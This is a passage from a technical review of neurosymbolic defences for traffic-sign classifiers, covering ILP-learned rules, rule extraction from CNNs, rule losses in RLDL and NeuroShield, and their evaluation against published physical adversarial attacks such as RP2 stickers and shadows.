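The main candidates score as follows:

| Conditions | Stop signs matched | Other signs matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| octagon | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| red, octagon | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| red, white, octagon | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Aleph returns the shorter of the two clauses that score 2:

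stop(X) ← red(X), octagon(X)

The clause is "X is a stop sign if X is red and an octagon". It covers both stop signs, so the procedure ends. A Japanese stop sign is a triangle, so the clause would not have covered it and the procedure would have run another round.

Red appears in this rule only because the examples include sign F, the counterfeit blue octagon. Without it, "octagon" alone would also score 2, and Aleph would return that rule instead. ILP keeps only the attributes it needs to separate the examples, but the case for rules as a defence depends on redundant attributes. A designer who wants colour in the rule has to supply negative examples that only colour can exclude, such as blue octagons, which are rare on real roads.

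Errors in the facts also change the rule. In a small photograph, an octagon looks much like a circle. If the software records sign B as a circle, sign B has the same recorded colour and shape as the speed limit sign, and no rule based on those two facts can separate them.

A learned clause also goes from attributes to class, the reverse of the rule in the previous section. Suppose an attack makes the network predict "keep right" for a stop sign while the attribute heads still return red and octagon. The rule "stop implies red and octagon" is satisfied because its premise is false, but the learned clause "red and octagon imply stop" is violated. Class-to-attribute rules can detect this attack only if they include one for "keep right". However, a clause from shape and colour to class is correct only for the four German classes that these two attributes identify.

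### The Surrey stop-sign detector

Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023), in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*, used ILP to build a stop-sign detector in which a learned rule, rather than a neural network, makes the final decision. The detector first removes the background and smooths the image. It then uses OpenCV, an image-processing library, to mark the pixels within fixed colour ranges, trace the outlines of the marked areas and fit a polygon to each outline. EasyOCR, a text reader, finds words and numbers. A word counts as "stop" if it shares at least three letters with it, so "stp" and "top" both pass.

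For one stop sign, this produced the facts red, white, octagon and a word close to "stop". For a speed limit sign, it produced red, white, circle and the number 30. Chaghazardi and colleagues gave such facts to Aleph and to Metagol, another ILP system, which fills in rule templates instead of generalising from one example. Both learned the same rule:

traffic_sign(A, stop_sign) ← has_word(A, W), closely_match(W, stop)

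Metagol needed one stop sign and one other sign to classify all the remaining unaltered images correctly. Aleph needed eight of each, and with two of each its accuracy was about 65%. These figures are averages over 100 random selections of training images. A companion workshop paper, *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection* by Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, used ten stop signs and ten others, so the full set was probably small. With twenty images, only four would be left for testing after Aleph trained on sixteen.

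The rule uses neither shape nor colour, although shape would separate the two signs above. With only one sign of each kind, "octagon" would usually have fitted as well as the word, so the rule Metagol produced probably depends more on its templates than on the data. Aleph normally favours shorter rules, so it may have excluded "octagon" because the polygon step got the shape of some signs wrong.

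The detector was then tested on stop signs altered by two published attacks. The first, robust physical perturbations (RP2), had three versions: a subtle change across the whole sign, stickers that imitate graffiti, and stickers in an abstract pattern. The second, adversarial camouflage (AdvCam), disguises the perturbation as stains. For comparison, both papers tested a convolutional network trained on the German benchmark. The workshop paper added a Siamese network, which learns from a few examples to judge whether two images show the same kind of sign.

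| Test images | German network, main paper | German network, workshop paper | Siamese network | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| RP2, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| RP2, graffiti | 0% | 0% | 35.9% | 100% |
| RP2, abstract | 6.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| AdvCam | 66.6% | 83.3% | 47.5% | 100% |

The rule's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. All the altered images were stop signs, so a program that always answered "stop" would also have scored 100%. The attacks were designed to make other networks return "speed limit 45" or "barber shop", neither of which is a class in the German benchmark, so the tests measured how well old adversarial examples transfer to the German network and to the rule. An adaptive attacker would target the word "stop" itself. Covering two of its letters should make the rule fail, and a sticker reading "shop"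 on another sign should satisfy it, because the two words share three letters. Neither paper includes such tests.

The detector still relies on neural networks, both to remove the background and to read the text with EasyOCR. Since the learned rule uses only the word, every decision depends on a network's reading of the text. This limits where the detector can work. It would miss stop signs that say "ALTO" or "ARRÊT", and the smallest photographs in the German benchmark, 15 pixels wide, leave fewer than four pixels per letter. The Surrey group used its rule only to classify, though later work has put ILP rules into a network's training loss.

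### Attribute tables written by hand

For traffic signs, a person can copy the rules from the traffic code instead of having them learned from data. A table with one row for each of the 43 German sign classes is enough. It lists stop as red and octagonal, "keep right" as blue and round, and so on. NeuroShield, a defence that combines rules with adversarial training, uses such a table.

The table also provides attribute labels, so nobody has to annotate the images one by one. The training program looks up each photograph's class and copies the attributes from that class's row. The labels therefore describe the sign as the law prescribes it, even when the photograph is so dark that red looks black or a sticker hides two of the corners. This may help an attribute head learn to ignore dirt and shadow, but the labels add no information about an individual image beyond its class.

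This creates a problem for the redundancy argument. A network can learn to recognise the class from any features that work, then derive the colour and shape from the class. Its predictions would agree with the table on every training image, even though the colour head might not depend on colour. An attack that changed the predicted class would then change the predicted attributes to match, so no rule would be violated. If a person labelled each photograph separately, it would be harder for the network to derive attributes from the class wherever the visible attributes differ from those in the table.

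One wrong entry in a table mislabels every photograph in its class, and the German benchmark averages more than a thousand photographs per class. Some entries also depend on which part of the sign the table records. A speed limit sign has a white face and a red border, so it gets the same colour as a stop sign only if the table records the border. The correct entries also vary by country. Warning triangles, for example, are white inside in Germany and yellow in Poland.

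Few objects outside traffic have a legally fixed appearance, so hand-written rules about them depend more on opinion. For example, Flinkow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 rule about cats, dogs and frogs is based on a reasonable judgment of which animals look alike, but it may not suit a particular photograph.

### Rules extracted from a trained network

Extraction starts with a trained network and replaces its last layers with a logic program. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) did this for networks that each sorted photographs of roads into three kinds of scene, chosen from desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. The last convolutional layer of each network had 512 filters, and each filter produces a grid of responses to an image. ERIC adds up the absolute values in the grid and counts the filter as true for that image if the total exceeds the filter's average over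 the training images, and as false otherwise.

Each image becomes a list of 512 true-or-false facts. A decision-tree algorithm learns which combinations of facts predict the class the network returns, and every path through the tree becomes a rule. One rule was "LW and not SG implies street", where LW and SG stand for filters. To find out what a filter responds to, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images that activated it most strongly and named it by hand. With the names filled in, the rule reads "crowd and no grass implies street".

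The rules lose accuracy because ERIC reduces each filter's response, which can have any strength, to true or false. With the best settings, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network, but the gap ranged from 0.1 to 20.8 points depending on which three scenes were used. Extracting rules from several layers at once lowered accuracy further and made the programs much longer.

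Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, refined each stage. The size of a filter's response is now the square root of the sum of its squared values, and the threshold for each filter is

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the training images. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then looks for conditions that cover many images of a class. If these also match images of other classes, it swaps the positive and negative examples and learns an exception. A typical result is "an image shows a bathroom if it has a bathtub and no bed, unless exception 1 applies".

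NeSyFOLD names the filters automatically, using images in which people have outlined and labelled every object. For each filter, it takes the ten images that produce the strongest responses and measures which objects fill the regions where the filter responds. A filter that responds to both cabinets and doors can receive both names. Such mixtures are common, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A concept can also be spread over several filters, so *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups similar filters before learning the rules.

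Padalkar and colleagues also tried their method on networks trained to use sparse filters, which means that an extra loss ties each class to a few strongly responding filters. The accuracies were:

| Images | Network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with sparse filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 63% | 64% | 67% |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 36% | 42% | 44% |
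| 43 German traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 75% | 85% |

On traffic signs, replacing the network's last layers with rules lowered accuracy by 23 points. With sparse filters the drop was 13 points, to 85%, although that accuracy varied by 13 points across five runs. The rules' fidelity, the share of images for which they return the same class as the network, was also 75% without sparse filters and 85% with them. Sparse filters shortened the rules from 418 conditions in total to 99. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues reportedly reduced the accuracy gap between the rules and the network to about 3% in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025).

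None of this produces the rule "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Padalkar and colleagues tested the automatic naming only on rooms and roads, where outlined images exist, so their traffic-sign rules refer to numbered filters. A person could inspect those filters and might find one for red borders, but the training doesn't require any filter to match an attribute in the traffic code.

### How extracted rules inherit spurious cues

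A network learns whatever distinguishes the classes in its training images, and rules extracted faithfully from the network reproduce what it learned. The rule "crowd and no grass implies street" worked because the network had seen only streets, forest roads and desert roads. When a photograph of a forest road showed people and no grass, the network and the extracted rules both classified it as a street. Fidelity cannot reveal such errors because it only measures whether the rules agree with the network.

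The standard example is a network that mistook a husky for a wolf because the training photographs of wolves had snow in the background. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) investigates which hidden layers represent background context in farm and plant images. Three of its five datasets came from the most biased group in an earlier study, which had graded eight datasets by how well networks could classify patches of context. In traffic sign images, a similar cue might be the trees behind a wild-animal warning sign. A rule loss that included "trees" among this sign's attributes would reinforce the network's reliance on the background.

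Learned symbols can also lose all connection to the image. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) tested systems in which a network supplies symbols to a logic program and learns only from whether the final answer is correct. On the Pathfinder test, these systems were about as accurate as an ordinary network, but they produced much the same pattern of symbols for every image, and it did not correspond to what the image showed. Under attack, they lost almost all their accuracy, while attacks on the ordinary network succeeded 71% of the time.

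### Extracted rules in a training loss

*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2025) uses extracted rules to retrain a network, but to remove bias rather than to resist attacks. NeSyFOLD extracts the rules, and a person marks which concepts each class should and should not depend on. For example, one network recognised desert roads partly by the sky, so the person marked "sky" as an unwanted concept for that class and "ground" as a wanted one.

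The next step turns each concept into a vector. For every filter named "sky" that counted towards "desert road", the program averages the filter's outputs over the ten images that activate it most, and then it averages across these filters. Retraining adds the following loss to cross-entropy:

L = Σ [ λ_B Σ_b cos(r, r_b) − λ_G Σ_g cos(r, r_g) ]

The outer sum covers all images and filters. Here r is a filter's output for an image, r_b is the vector of an unwanted concept, and r_g is the vector of a wanted one. Cosine similarity (cos) is largest when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss pushes filters away from unwanted concepts with a weight of 0.05 and towards wanted ones with a weight of 0.001. During retraining, a filter may start responding to a different kind of sky, so the program extracts new rules and updates the vectors every five passes through the images.

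Across six sets of two or three scenes, the share of images that the rules classified using an unwanted concept fell by 58% on average. The rule sets also shrank by about 65%. Accuracy stayed similar with two scenes, but with three it fell in two sets and rose in one. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a network with lower accuracy on these photographs might do better on photographs from another source. Their experiments did not test this or include adversarial examples.

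Unlike the rule losses of the previous section, this loss contains no logical formula. A person reads the extracted rules to see what the network has learned, and the training signal comes from that person's list of concepts. This human review is hard to omit because a loss that enforced the unedited rules would train the network to match a simplified copy of itself. On German traffic signs, NeSyFOLD's copy was wrong about a quarter of the time.

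## Rules learned from examples and tested on altered stop signs

After building the stop-sign detector, the same University of Surrey group used learned rules in training a neural network. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2024) call the method Robust Logic-infused Deep Learning (RLDL) in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*. An ILP system learns one rule for each kind of sign, and a rule loss penalises the network when its predicted class, shape and colour fit none of the rules. The group then tested the network on photographs of signs that other researchers had altered to mislead classifiers.

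Earlier work had investigated how logical constraints affect a network's resistance to adversarial attacks, although Chaghazardi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had. In 2019, DL2 was already searching for perturbations that break a rule. Adilova (2021), in *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, reported first experiments on common-sense rules and the robustness of a network that labels the regions of an image. *MultiGuard* (2022) cites a paper called "Can domain knowledge alleviate adversarial attacks in multi-label classifiers?", and *LESSON* (2024) lists domain knowledge among the existing defences for such classifiers. Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2023), in *LOGICDEF*, built a defence on inductive reasoning about scenes, and the *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, the code for a paper on provable robustness through logical reasoning, includes an experiment on road signs. RLDL seems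 to be new in combining rules from ILP, their use in a loss, and tests on physically altered traffic signs.

### Three outputs and eleven rules

The network is adapted from a public convolutional network for the German benchmark, the same network that failed on most of the altered stop signs in the group's earlier tests. The adapted version has three outputs, which give probabilities for 11 classes, five shapes and four colours. Chaghazardi and colleagues trained it on 1,650 photographs, 150 from each of 11 GTSRB classes, making 20 passes in batches of 32, or just over 1,000 weight updates. They trained each version of the network ten times, tested it on 50 photographs per class, and averaged the accuracies.

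Aleph learned the rules from facts that people supplied, whereas the earlier detector took its facts from image-processing software. In the paper's example, sign A is a red circle and a "no passing" sign, and sign B is a black circle and some other sign. Aleph returns

no_passing(X) ← circle(X), red(X)

This is false for German road signs, because every speed limit sign is also a red circle if the border determines the colour. More examples would not fix it, since shape and colour identify only four of the 43 German classes.

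The error does no harm because the next step discards the arrow. RLDL stores each rule as a row of three index numbers, for the class, shape and colour. The eleven rows form an 11 by 3 matrix, smaller than the 11 by 20 matrix of an earlier method that had a column for every possible value. The rows for "no passing" and a speed limit can both contain "circle" and "red" without conflict, because each row now records only a permitted combination.

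This makes the matrix equivalent to a hand-written attribute table. Chaghazardi and colleagues chose ILP because rules from human experts may be incomplete or suboptimal, but here every class has one fixed shape and one fixed colour, and the training images are already labelled with both, so the rows repeat the labels. Aleph's preference for short rules could also cause a problem, because the loss algorithm needs all three entries in every row, and a stop-sign rule that uses only the octagon would leave the colour entry empty.

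### From the matrix to the loss

For each training image, the program computes the rule loss in four steps:

1. For each row, it looks up the probabilities that the network gives to that row's class, shape and colour.
2. It combines the three with a t-norm, either the product or the minimum. Chaghazardi and colleagues call the two versions RLDL Product and RLDL Gödel.
3. It takes the highest result among the eleven rows. Both versions use the maximum here, which is the Gödel "or".
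4. It subtracts this result from 1.

As a formula, with T for the t-norm and n for the row:

L_rule = 1 − maxₙ T(p_class(n), p_shape(n), p_colour(n))

In the paper's example, the network gives a "no passing" sign 0.7 for "circle", 0.8 for "no passing" and 0.9 for "red". The row's satisfaction is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 with the product and 0.7 with the minimum. If no other row scores higher, the rule loss is 0.496 with the product and 0.3 with the minimum.

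The total loss adds this to three ordinary cross-entropies:

L = L_class + L_shape + L_colour + L_rule

There is no adjustable weight, so λ is 1. The rule loss can never exceed 1, while each cross-entropy can grow without limit.

The formula is one long "or": the sign is a stop sign and octagonal and red, or it is a "no passing" sign and round and red, and so on for all eleven classes. It contains no implication, so the network cannot satisfy it by weakening a premise. With several fuzzy logics, networks did this on CIFAR-10, which ruined their accuracy. The maximum, however, creates a different weakness.

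### Predictions that are consistent but wrong

The rule loss does not use the correct label. If the image shows a stop sign and the network predicts "speed limit", "circle" and "red" with a probability of 0.95 each, the rule loss under the minimum is only 0.05, because these predictions fit a speed limit row. The table compares this with two better predictions for the same stop sign.

| Prediction for a stop sign | Rule loss, minimum | Rule loss, product | Sum of cross-entropies |
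|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, circle, red, each at 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 | at least 6.0 |
| Speed limit, octagon, red, each at 0.95 | at least 0.95 | at least 0.95 | at least 3.1 |
| Stop at 0.6, octagon at 0.6, red at 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.1 |

The rule loss is lowest for the worst prediction, the confident mistake, and highest for the second, which has the right shape. Under the minimum, the hesitant but correct prediction has eight times the loss of the confident mistake. Only cross-entropy ranks the three predictions correctly.

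The gradients at the logits show that, with λ = 1, the rule loss can slow the correction of a consistent mistake on a labelled image but cannot reverse it. For a wrong class with probability p, cross-entropy pushes the logit down with strength p. If the rule loss favours that class, it pushes the logit up with strength at most p(1 − p), leaving a net downward push of at least p². At p = 0.95 the rule loss hardly matters (0.05 against 0.95), but at p = 0.5 it can cancel up to half of the correction. Above λ = 2, it could reverse the correction at p = 0.5. On unlabelled images, no cross-entropy term would oppose it.

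Mistakes that are consistent with the rules matter at test time too. Chaghazardi and colleagues motivate their method by comparison with human perception, in which someone who recognises a sign's many-sided outline will not take it for a speed limit. The trained RLDL network lacks this safeguard because it returns its most probable class whatever shape it predicts. If a designer added a check against the matrix, an attacker could choose the wrong row that already scores highest and raise its three probabilities together. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) studies attacks of this general kind, in which the wrong labels still agree with one another.

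For a German stop sign, the nearest such row is the speed limit sign. Both signs have a red border, so the attacker needs to change only the class and the shape, and in a small photograph an octagon already resembles a circle. Existing attacks tend to produce this error. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced the RP2 attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put stickers on a stop sign to mislead a network trained on the German benchmark. From 15 camera positions, the network classified the sign as "speed limit 80" twelve times, "keep right" once and "stop" twice.

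### What the rule loss adds to a correct prediction

Once the network predicts most training images correctly, the highest-scoring row is usually the correct one. The rule loss then raises the same three outputs that cross-entropy is already raising. For the example with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the upward signals at the logits are:

| Output | Cross-entropy | Added by the product | Added by the minimum |
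|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| No passing, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Red, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The product strengthens all three signals by the same proportion, here about half. That proportion equals the row's satisfaction, so it is largest for images that the network already predicts confidently. RLDL uses the Adam optimiser, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so strengthening every signal equally would change very little. The product's remaining effect is to shift emphasis towards those easy images. The minimum strengthens only the weakest output's signal, almost doubling it as the probability approaches 1.

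Neither effect depends on logic, since adjustable weights on the three cross-entropies could produce much the same effects without rules. Because the rows repeat the labels, a network that fits all three labels perfectly also has a rule loss of zero, so the rules can never exclude a solution that the labels allow. If the rule loss improves robustness, it must do so by changing the path that training takes, for example by training the weakest output more. The rule loss might help more on attacked images, where the predicted class and attributes disagree, but RLDL computes it only on unaltered ones.

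### The altered signs

Chaghazardi and colleagues used six test sets:

| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| Normal | Unaltered photographs from the German benchmark |
| Subtle | A printed stop sign with faint changes across its surface |
| LoveHate | A real stop sign with stickers that spell LOVE and HATE |
| Dart | Traffic signs with perturbations designed to survive printing and changing views |
| Shadow | Signs with a natural-looking shadow across them |
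| Dirty | Soiled signs from a dataset called GRATS |

Subtle and LoveHate come from RP2. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues looked for a single perturbation δ that would work in many photographs xᵢ of the same sign, by minimising

c · ‖M · δ‖ + N(δ) + averageᵢ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

The first term, weighted by c, keeps the perturbation small. M is a mask that confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign. N(δ) grows when the perturbation uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the cross-entropy for the attacker's chosen class y*, averaged over photographs taken from different distances and angles. Tᵢ tilts and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each photograph. To place the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search with a mask over the whole sign and a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. They then ran it again with a smaller mask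 over the spots where those changes had gathered.

The target was a small network they had trained on 17 classes of American signs, with 91% accuracy. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The network classified the subtle poster as "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. It classified the sign with the LOVE and HATE stickers as "speed limit 45" from ten positions, "stop" from four and "yield" from one. The five exceptions were all within 10 feet of the sign.

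In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) made the Dart images in much the same way as the altered signs and logos in *Rogue Signs*. *DARTS* also describes signs made by lenticular printing, which show one picture to the driver and another to a camera at a different angle. No classifier can correct for this, because the camera receives an image of the wrong sign. The altered logos in *DARTS* have no correct class, so RLDL's accuracy on Dart can only refer to altered traffic signs.

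The Shadow set comes from *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), whose attack needs no contact with the sign because anything that blocks the light can cast the shadow. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) classifies the attack as black-box and notes that it succeeded on both digital images and physical signs.

### Results

On unaltered stop signs, RLDL Gödel was marginally more accurate than the baseline. On all five sets of altered stop signs, RLDL Gödel was the most accurate, followed by RLDL Product and then the baseline. Chaghazardi and colleagues also compared the models on several kinds of sign from the Dart set, and the RLDL versions did better on most but not all of them. The paper shows the accuracies only in bar charts, without stating the values or the variation across the ten training runs in the text, so the ranking of the three models is much better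 established than the size of the differences in accuracy.

The baseline is fair because it is the same network with the same three outputs and learns from the same shape and colour labels. Those labels therefore cannot explain the difference between RLDL and the baseline. The group did not test a network without them, so how much they help is unknown. However, RLDL's rule loss also changes how strongly training acts on each output, as the table of signals shows. An even fairer baseline would reproduce that change without any rules.

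RLDL Gödel did better than RLDL Product, which is a little surprising because the minimum sends a signal to only one output per image. Chaghazardi and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible explanation is that the weakest output for a stop sign is often its shape, which separates it from a speed limit, and that this output benefits from the extra training. Another is that the product has almost no effect at first. A new network that gives equal probability to all classes, shapes and colours has a product of 1/220 for every row, compared with a minimum of 1/11, so the product adds very little until the network has learned most of the task.

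### Limits of the evidence

As in the tests of the earlier stop-sign detector, none of the attacks targeted the networks in the comparison. Eykholt and colleagues described using their method without access to the target network as an open question. An attack with full access to RLDL's weights would probably do far more damage. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) finds only a limited number of realistic white-box attacks on sign classifiers, which makes ready-made images tempting, but PGD against the class output would have been simple to add. One advantage of ready-made images is that they don't use RLDL's gradients, so gradient masking cannot have produced these results.

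The test sets also mix the effect of the attack with the effect of unfamiliar photographs. The Normal images come from the same benchmark as the training images, whereas Subtle and LoveHate show American stop signs photographed by someone else with another camera. A network trained on 150 German stop signs might misclassify some of those photographs even without the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues allowed for this by counting an attack as successful only if the network correctly classified a clean sign photographed from the same position. The RLDL comparison includes no clean photographs of the American signs, so its gains may partly reflect better generalisation to new images. Digital alterations avoid the problem because every altered image has an unaltered original. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study shadows, patches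 of light and simulated obstructions.

The test sets may also be very small. If Subtle and LoveHate each contain one photograph for each of the 15 camera positions, a single photograph accounts for almost 7 percentage points of accuracy. Averaging over ten training runs reduces the influence of random starting weights, but it cannot make up for a shortage of test images.

Most of the results concern stop signs, which are the most favourable case for rules about shape and colour. Such rules cannot tell one speed limit from another. The results for other signs in the Dart set partly make up for this narrow focus, but they also vary the most.

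The networks also saw only a small part of the benchmark, 1,650 training images. Almost any additional training signal can help when data are scarce. Chaghazardi and colleagues regard the small dataset as evidence of how well RLDL learns from limited data, and they recommend a larger one for future work. No one has yet trained both models on the full benchmark, where the baseline might catch up.

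The comparison also omits adversarial training. On a poster about RLDL, Chaghazardi and colleagues mention it as existing research, but they did not train a network that way. It is hard to guess how such a network would have done on these images, because adversarial training usually prepares a network for faint changes to every pixel rather than stickers or shadows. Sitawarin and colleagues found that adversarial training protected less well against altered logos and blank signs than against altered traffic signs. *NeuroShield* (2026), from another group, includes the missing comparison.

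## Rules combined with adversarial training in NeuroShield

*NeuroShield*, which Ali Shafiee Sarvestani, Jason Schmidt and Arman Roohi published in January 2026, combines a rule loss with adversarial training. It attacks each training photograph with FGSM or PGD and applies the rule loss to both the original and the attacked copy. The paper compares these networks with networks trained on the same attacks without rules. With PGD training, the rules raised accuracy under PGD from 38.65% to 56.00%. However, the network without rules classified only 4.5% of unaltered test images correctly, so something was probably wrong with the baseline.

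### The network and its attribute table

NeuroShield starts from ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. The standard version shrinks the image early, which suits large photographs but loses detail in small ones. Sarvestani and colleagues therefore replaced the first layer's 7 by 7 filters with 3 by 3 filters and removed the pooling layer that follows. The network reduces each photograph to 512 numbers, which all the output branches use. One branch predicts the class. The others are attribute heads, each with a layer of 128 units followed by one output per possible value, such as five for shape or six for colour.

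The rules come from a hand-written table. For each of the 43 classes, it lists the shape, the fill and border colours, the type of icon or digit, and a category. A stop sign, for example, is a red octagon with a white border and a "STOP" icon, in the category of priority signs.

Unlike RLDL, NeuroShield trains on the full German benchmark. It starts from random weights and makes only ten passes through the images. Sarvestani and colleagues kept training short so that the network would depend more on the rules than on low-level details of the dataset. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

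### A target that includes similar signs

The total loss has three terms:

L = cross-entropy + λ_logic · L_joint + λ_semantic · L_semantic

The semantic term begins with the correct class y and finds the set S(y) of all classes that have the same attributes. It then builds a target distribution q, which gives every class in the set the same probability, 1/|S(y)|, and all other classes zero. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities p are from this target:

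L_semantic = Σ₍ᵢ ∈ S₍y₎₎ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Sarvestani and colleagues give the speed limit signs as an example of such a set. The German benchmark has eight of them, so each gets a target of 0.125. For a photograph of a "speed limit 30" sign, two predictions compare as follows:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Semantic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 for "30", 0.01 for each of the other seven | 0.07 | 1.96 |
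| 0.125 for each of the eight | 2.08 | 0 |

The semantic term is lowest for a network that does not distinguish 30 from 80. Cross-entropy is lowest for a network that gives the correct class a probability of 1, so the sum of the two terms is lowest somewhere in between. The paper does not state the value of λ_semantic, but if it were 0.5, the prediction that minimizes the sum would give a probability of about 0.71 to "30" and 0.04 to each of the others.

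This is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others to make the network less overconfident. Ordinary label smoothing gives a share to every other class, while NeuroShield's version gives it only to similar signs. The term contains no logical formula. Despite its name, it favours an even spread of probability, whereas the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues favours confidence in a single class. The term is a second copy of cross-entropy if no other class shares the correct sign's attributes, which is presumably the case for the stop sign.

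Sarvestani and colleagues argue that the semantic term makes mistakes easier to interpret, because a network that misclassifies a sign will at least return a similar one. However, speed limit signs for 30 and 80 are similar, and reading 80 instead of 30 is one of the more dangerous mistakes a car can make.

### The joint rule loss

The rules themselves enter through the logic term. Sarvestani and colleagues first tried a separate implication for each attribute, such as "stop implies octagon". Its degree of truth was the attribute's probability divided by the class's probability, with a maximum of 1, which is the Goguen implication. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, this had little effect on robustness. They then combined all the attributes in one ratio:

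T = min( Πⱼ pⱼ^wⱼ / p_class , 1 )

L_joint = −log T

Here p_class is the network's confidence in the class, and pⱼ is the probability it gives to the value the table lists for attribute j. The paper's formulas also contain a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weights wⱼ change after each pass through the images, and the attributes that the network predicts least accurately get higher weights.

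Suppose that the network gives a stop sign a class probability of 0.9 and its three attributes probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, and that all weights are 1. The product of the attributes is 0.684. Dividing by 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.76, and the loss is about 0.27. Training can reduce it in several ways:

| Change | Ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Raise the weakest attribute from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.16 |
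| Lower the class from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.855 | 0.16 |
| Raise all three attributes to 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower the class to 0.68 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the class probability by 0.1 reduces the loss as much as raising the weakest attribute by 0.1. If the class probability falls to 0.68, the loss drops to zero even though no attribute has improved. The joint loss therefore has the weak-premise problem that ruined accuracy in several of Flinkow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. NeuroShield kept its clean accuracy, presumably because the other two terms push the class probability back up.

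### How close the joint loss is to attribute labels

The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference. As long as the ratio is below 1,

L_joint = Σⱼ wⱼ (−log pⱼ) − (−log p_class)

When the network predicts the correct class, each −log pⱼ is the ordinary cross-entropy for an attribute label, and −log p_class is the cross-entropy for the class label. The joint loss is then the weighted cross-entropy of the attributes minus the cross-entropy of the class. Adding it to the class cross-entropy gives

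(1 − λ_logic) · class cross-entropy + λ_logic · Σⱼ wⱼ · attribute cross-entropyⱼ

On correctly classified images, then, the rule loss trains the attribute heads exactly as attribute labels would, but also cancels part of the training of the class output. At λ_logic = 1, it cancels the class cross-entropy completely, and only the semantic term raises the class probability. The cancellation continues until the class probability has fallen to the product of the attributes, at which point the joint loss no longer applies. The training program sets λ_logic for each batch and raises it when the network is uncertain or wrong, but the paper doesn't give its range.

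This may explain why the joint loss worked better than separate implications. In the example above, separate implications would train only the attribute at 0.8, because it is the only one less probable than the class, and its loss would be 0.12. The joint loss trains all three attributes, which makes it more similar to ordinary training on attribute labels. As printed, the total loss has no other term for the attribute heads, so the joint loss may be the only thing that trains them.

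The rule's effect on misclassified images depends on whether the code uses the predicted class or the correct one. The paper describes p_class as the confidence in the predicted class, which may be wrong. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the rule then requires a circle, and training pushes the shape head towards "circle" for a photograph of an octagon. The higher λ_logic on misclassified images would make this worse. If the code uses the correct class, the problem does not arise.

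### The reported accuracies

The table gives the results for all eight ways of training, with both attacks at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| FGSM | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| PGD | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.40% | 46.70% | 34.10% |
| PGD and clean images | 7.00% | 44.3% | 39.70% |
| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
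| FGSM with rules | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
| PGD with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

When the rules were used without adversarial training, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points under FGSM but fell by 5.6 points under PGD. Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that "symbolic logic alone is not enough". This result is a reason for caution about RLDL, which was also trained on unaltered images but was tested only against attacks designed for other networks.

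Combined with adversarial training, the rules appear to help a great deal. *NeuroShield* claims in its abstract that they make the gain in robustness roughly three times as large as adversarial training alone does. The claim holds for one of the two attacks:

| Attack in training and testing | Gain without rules | Gain with rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.3 points | 26.4 points | 3.2 |
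| PGD | 13.15 points | 30.5 points | 2.3 |

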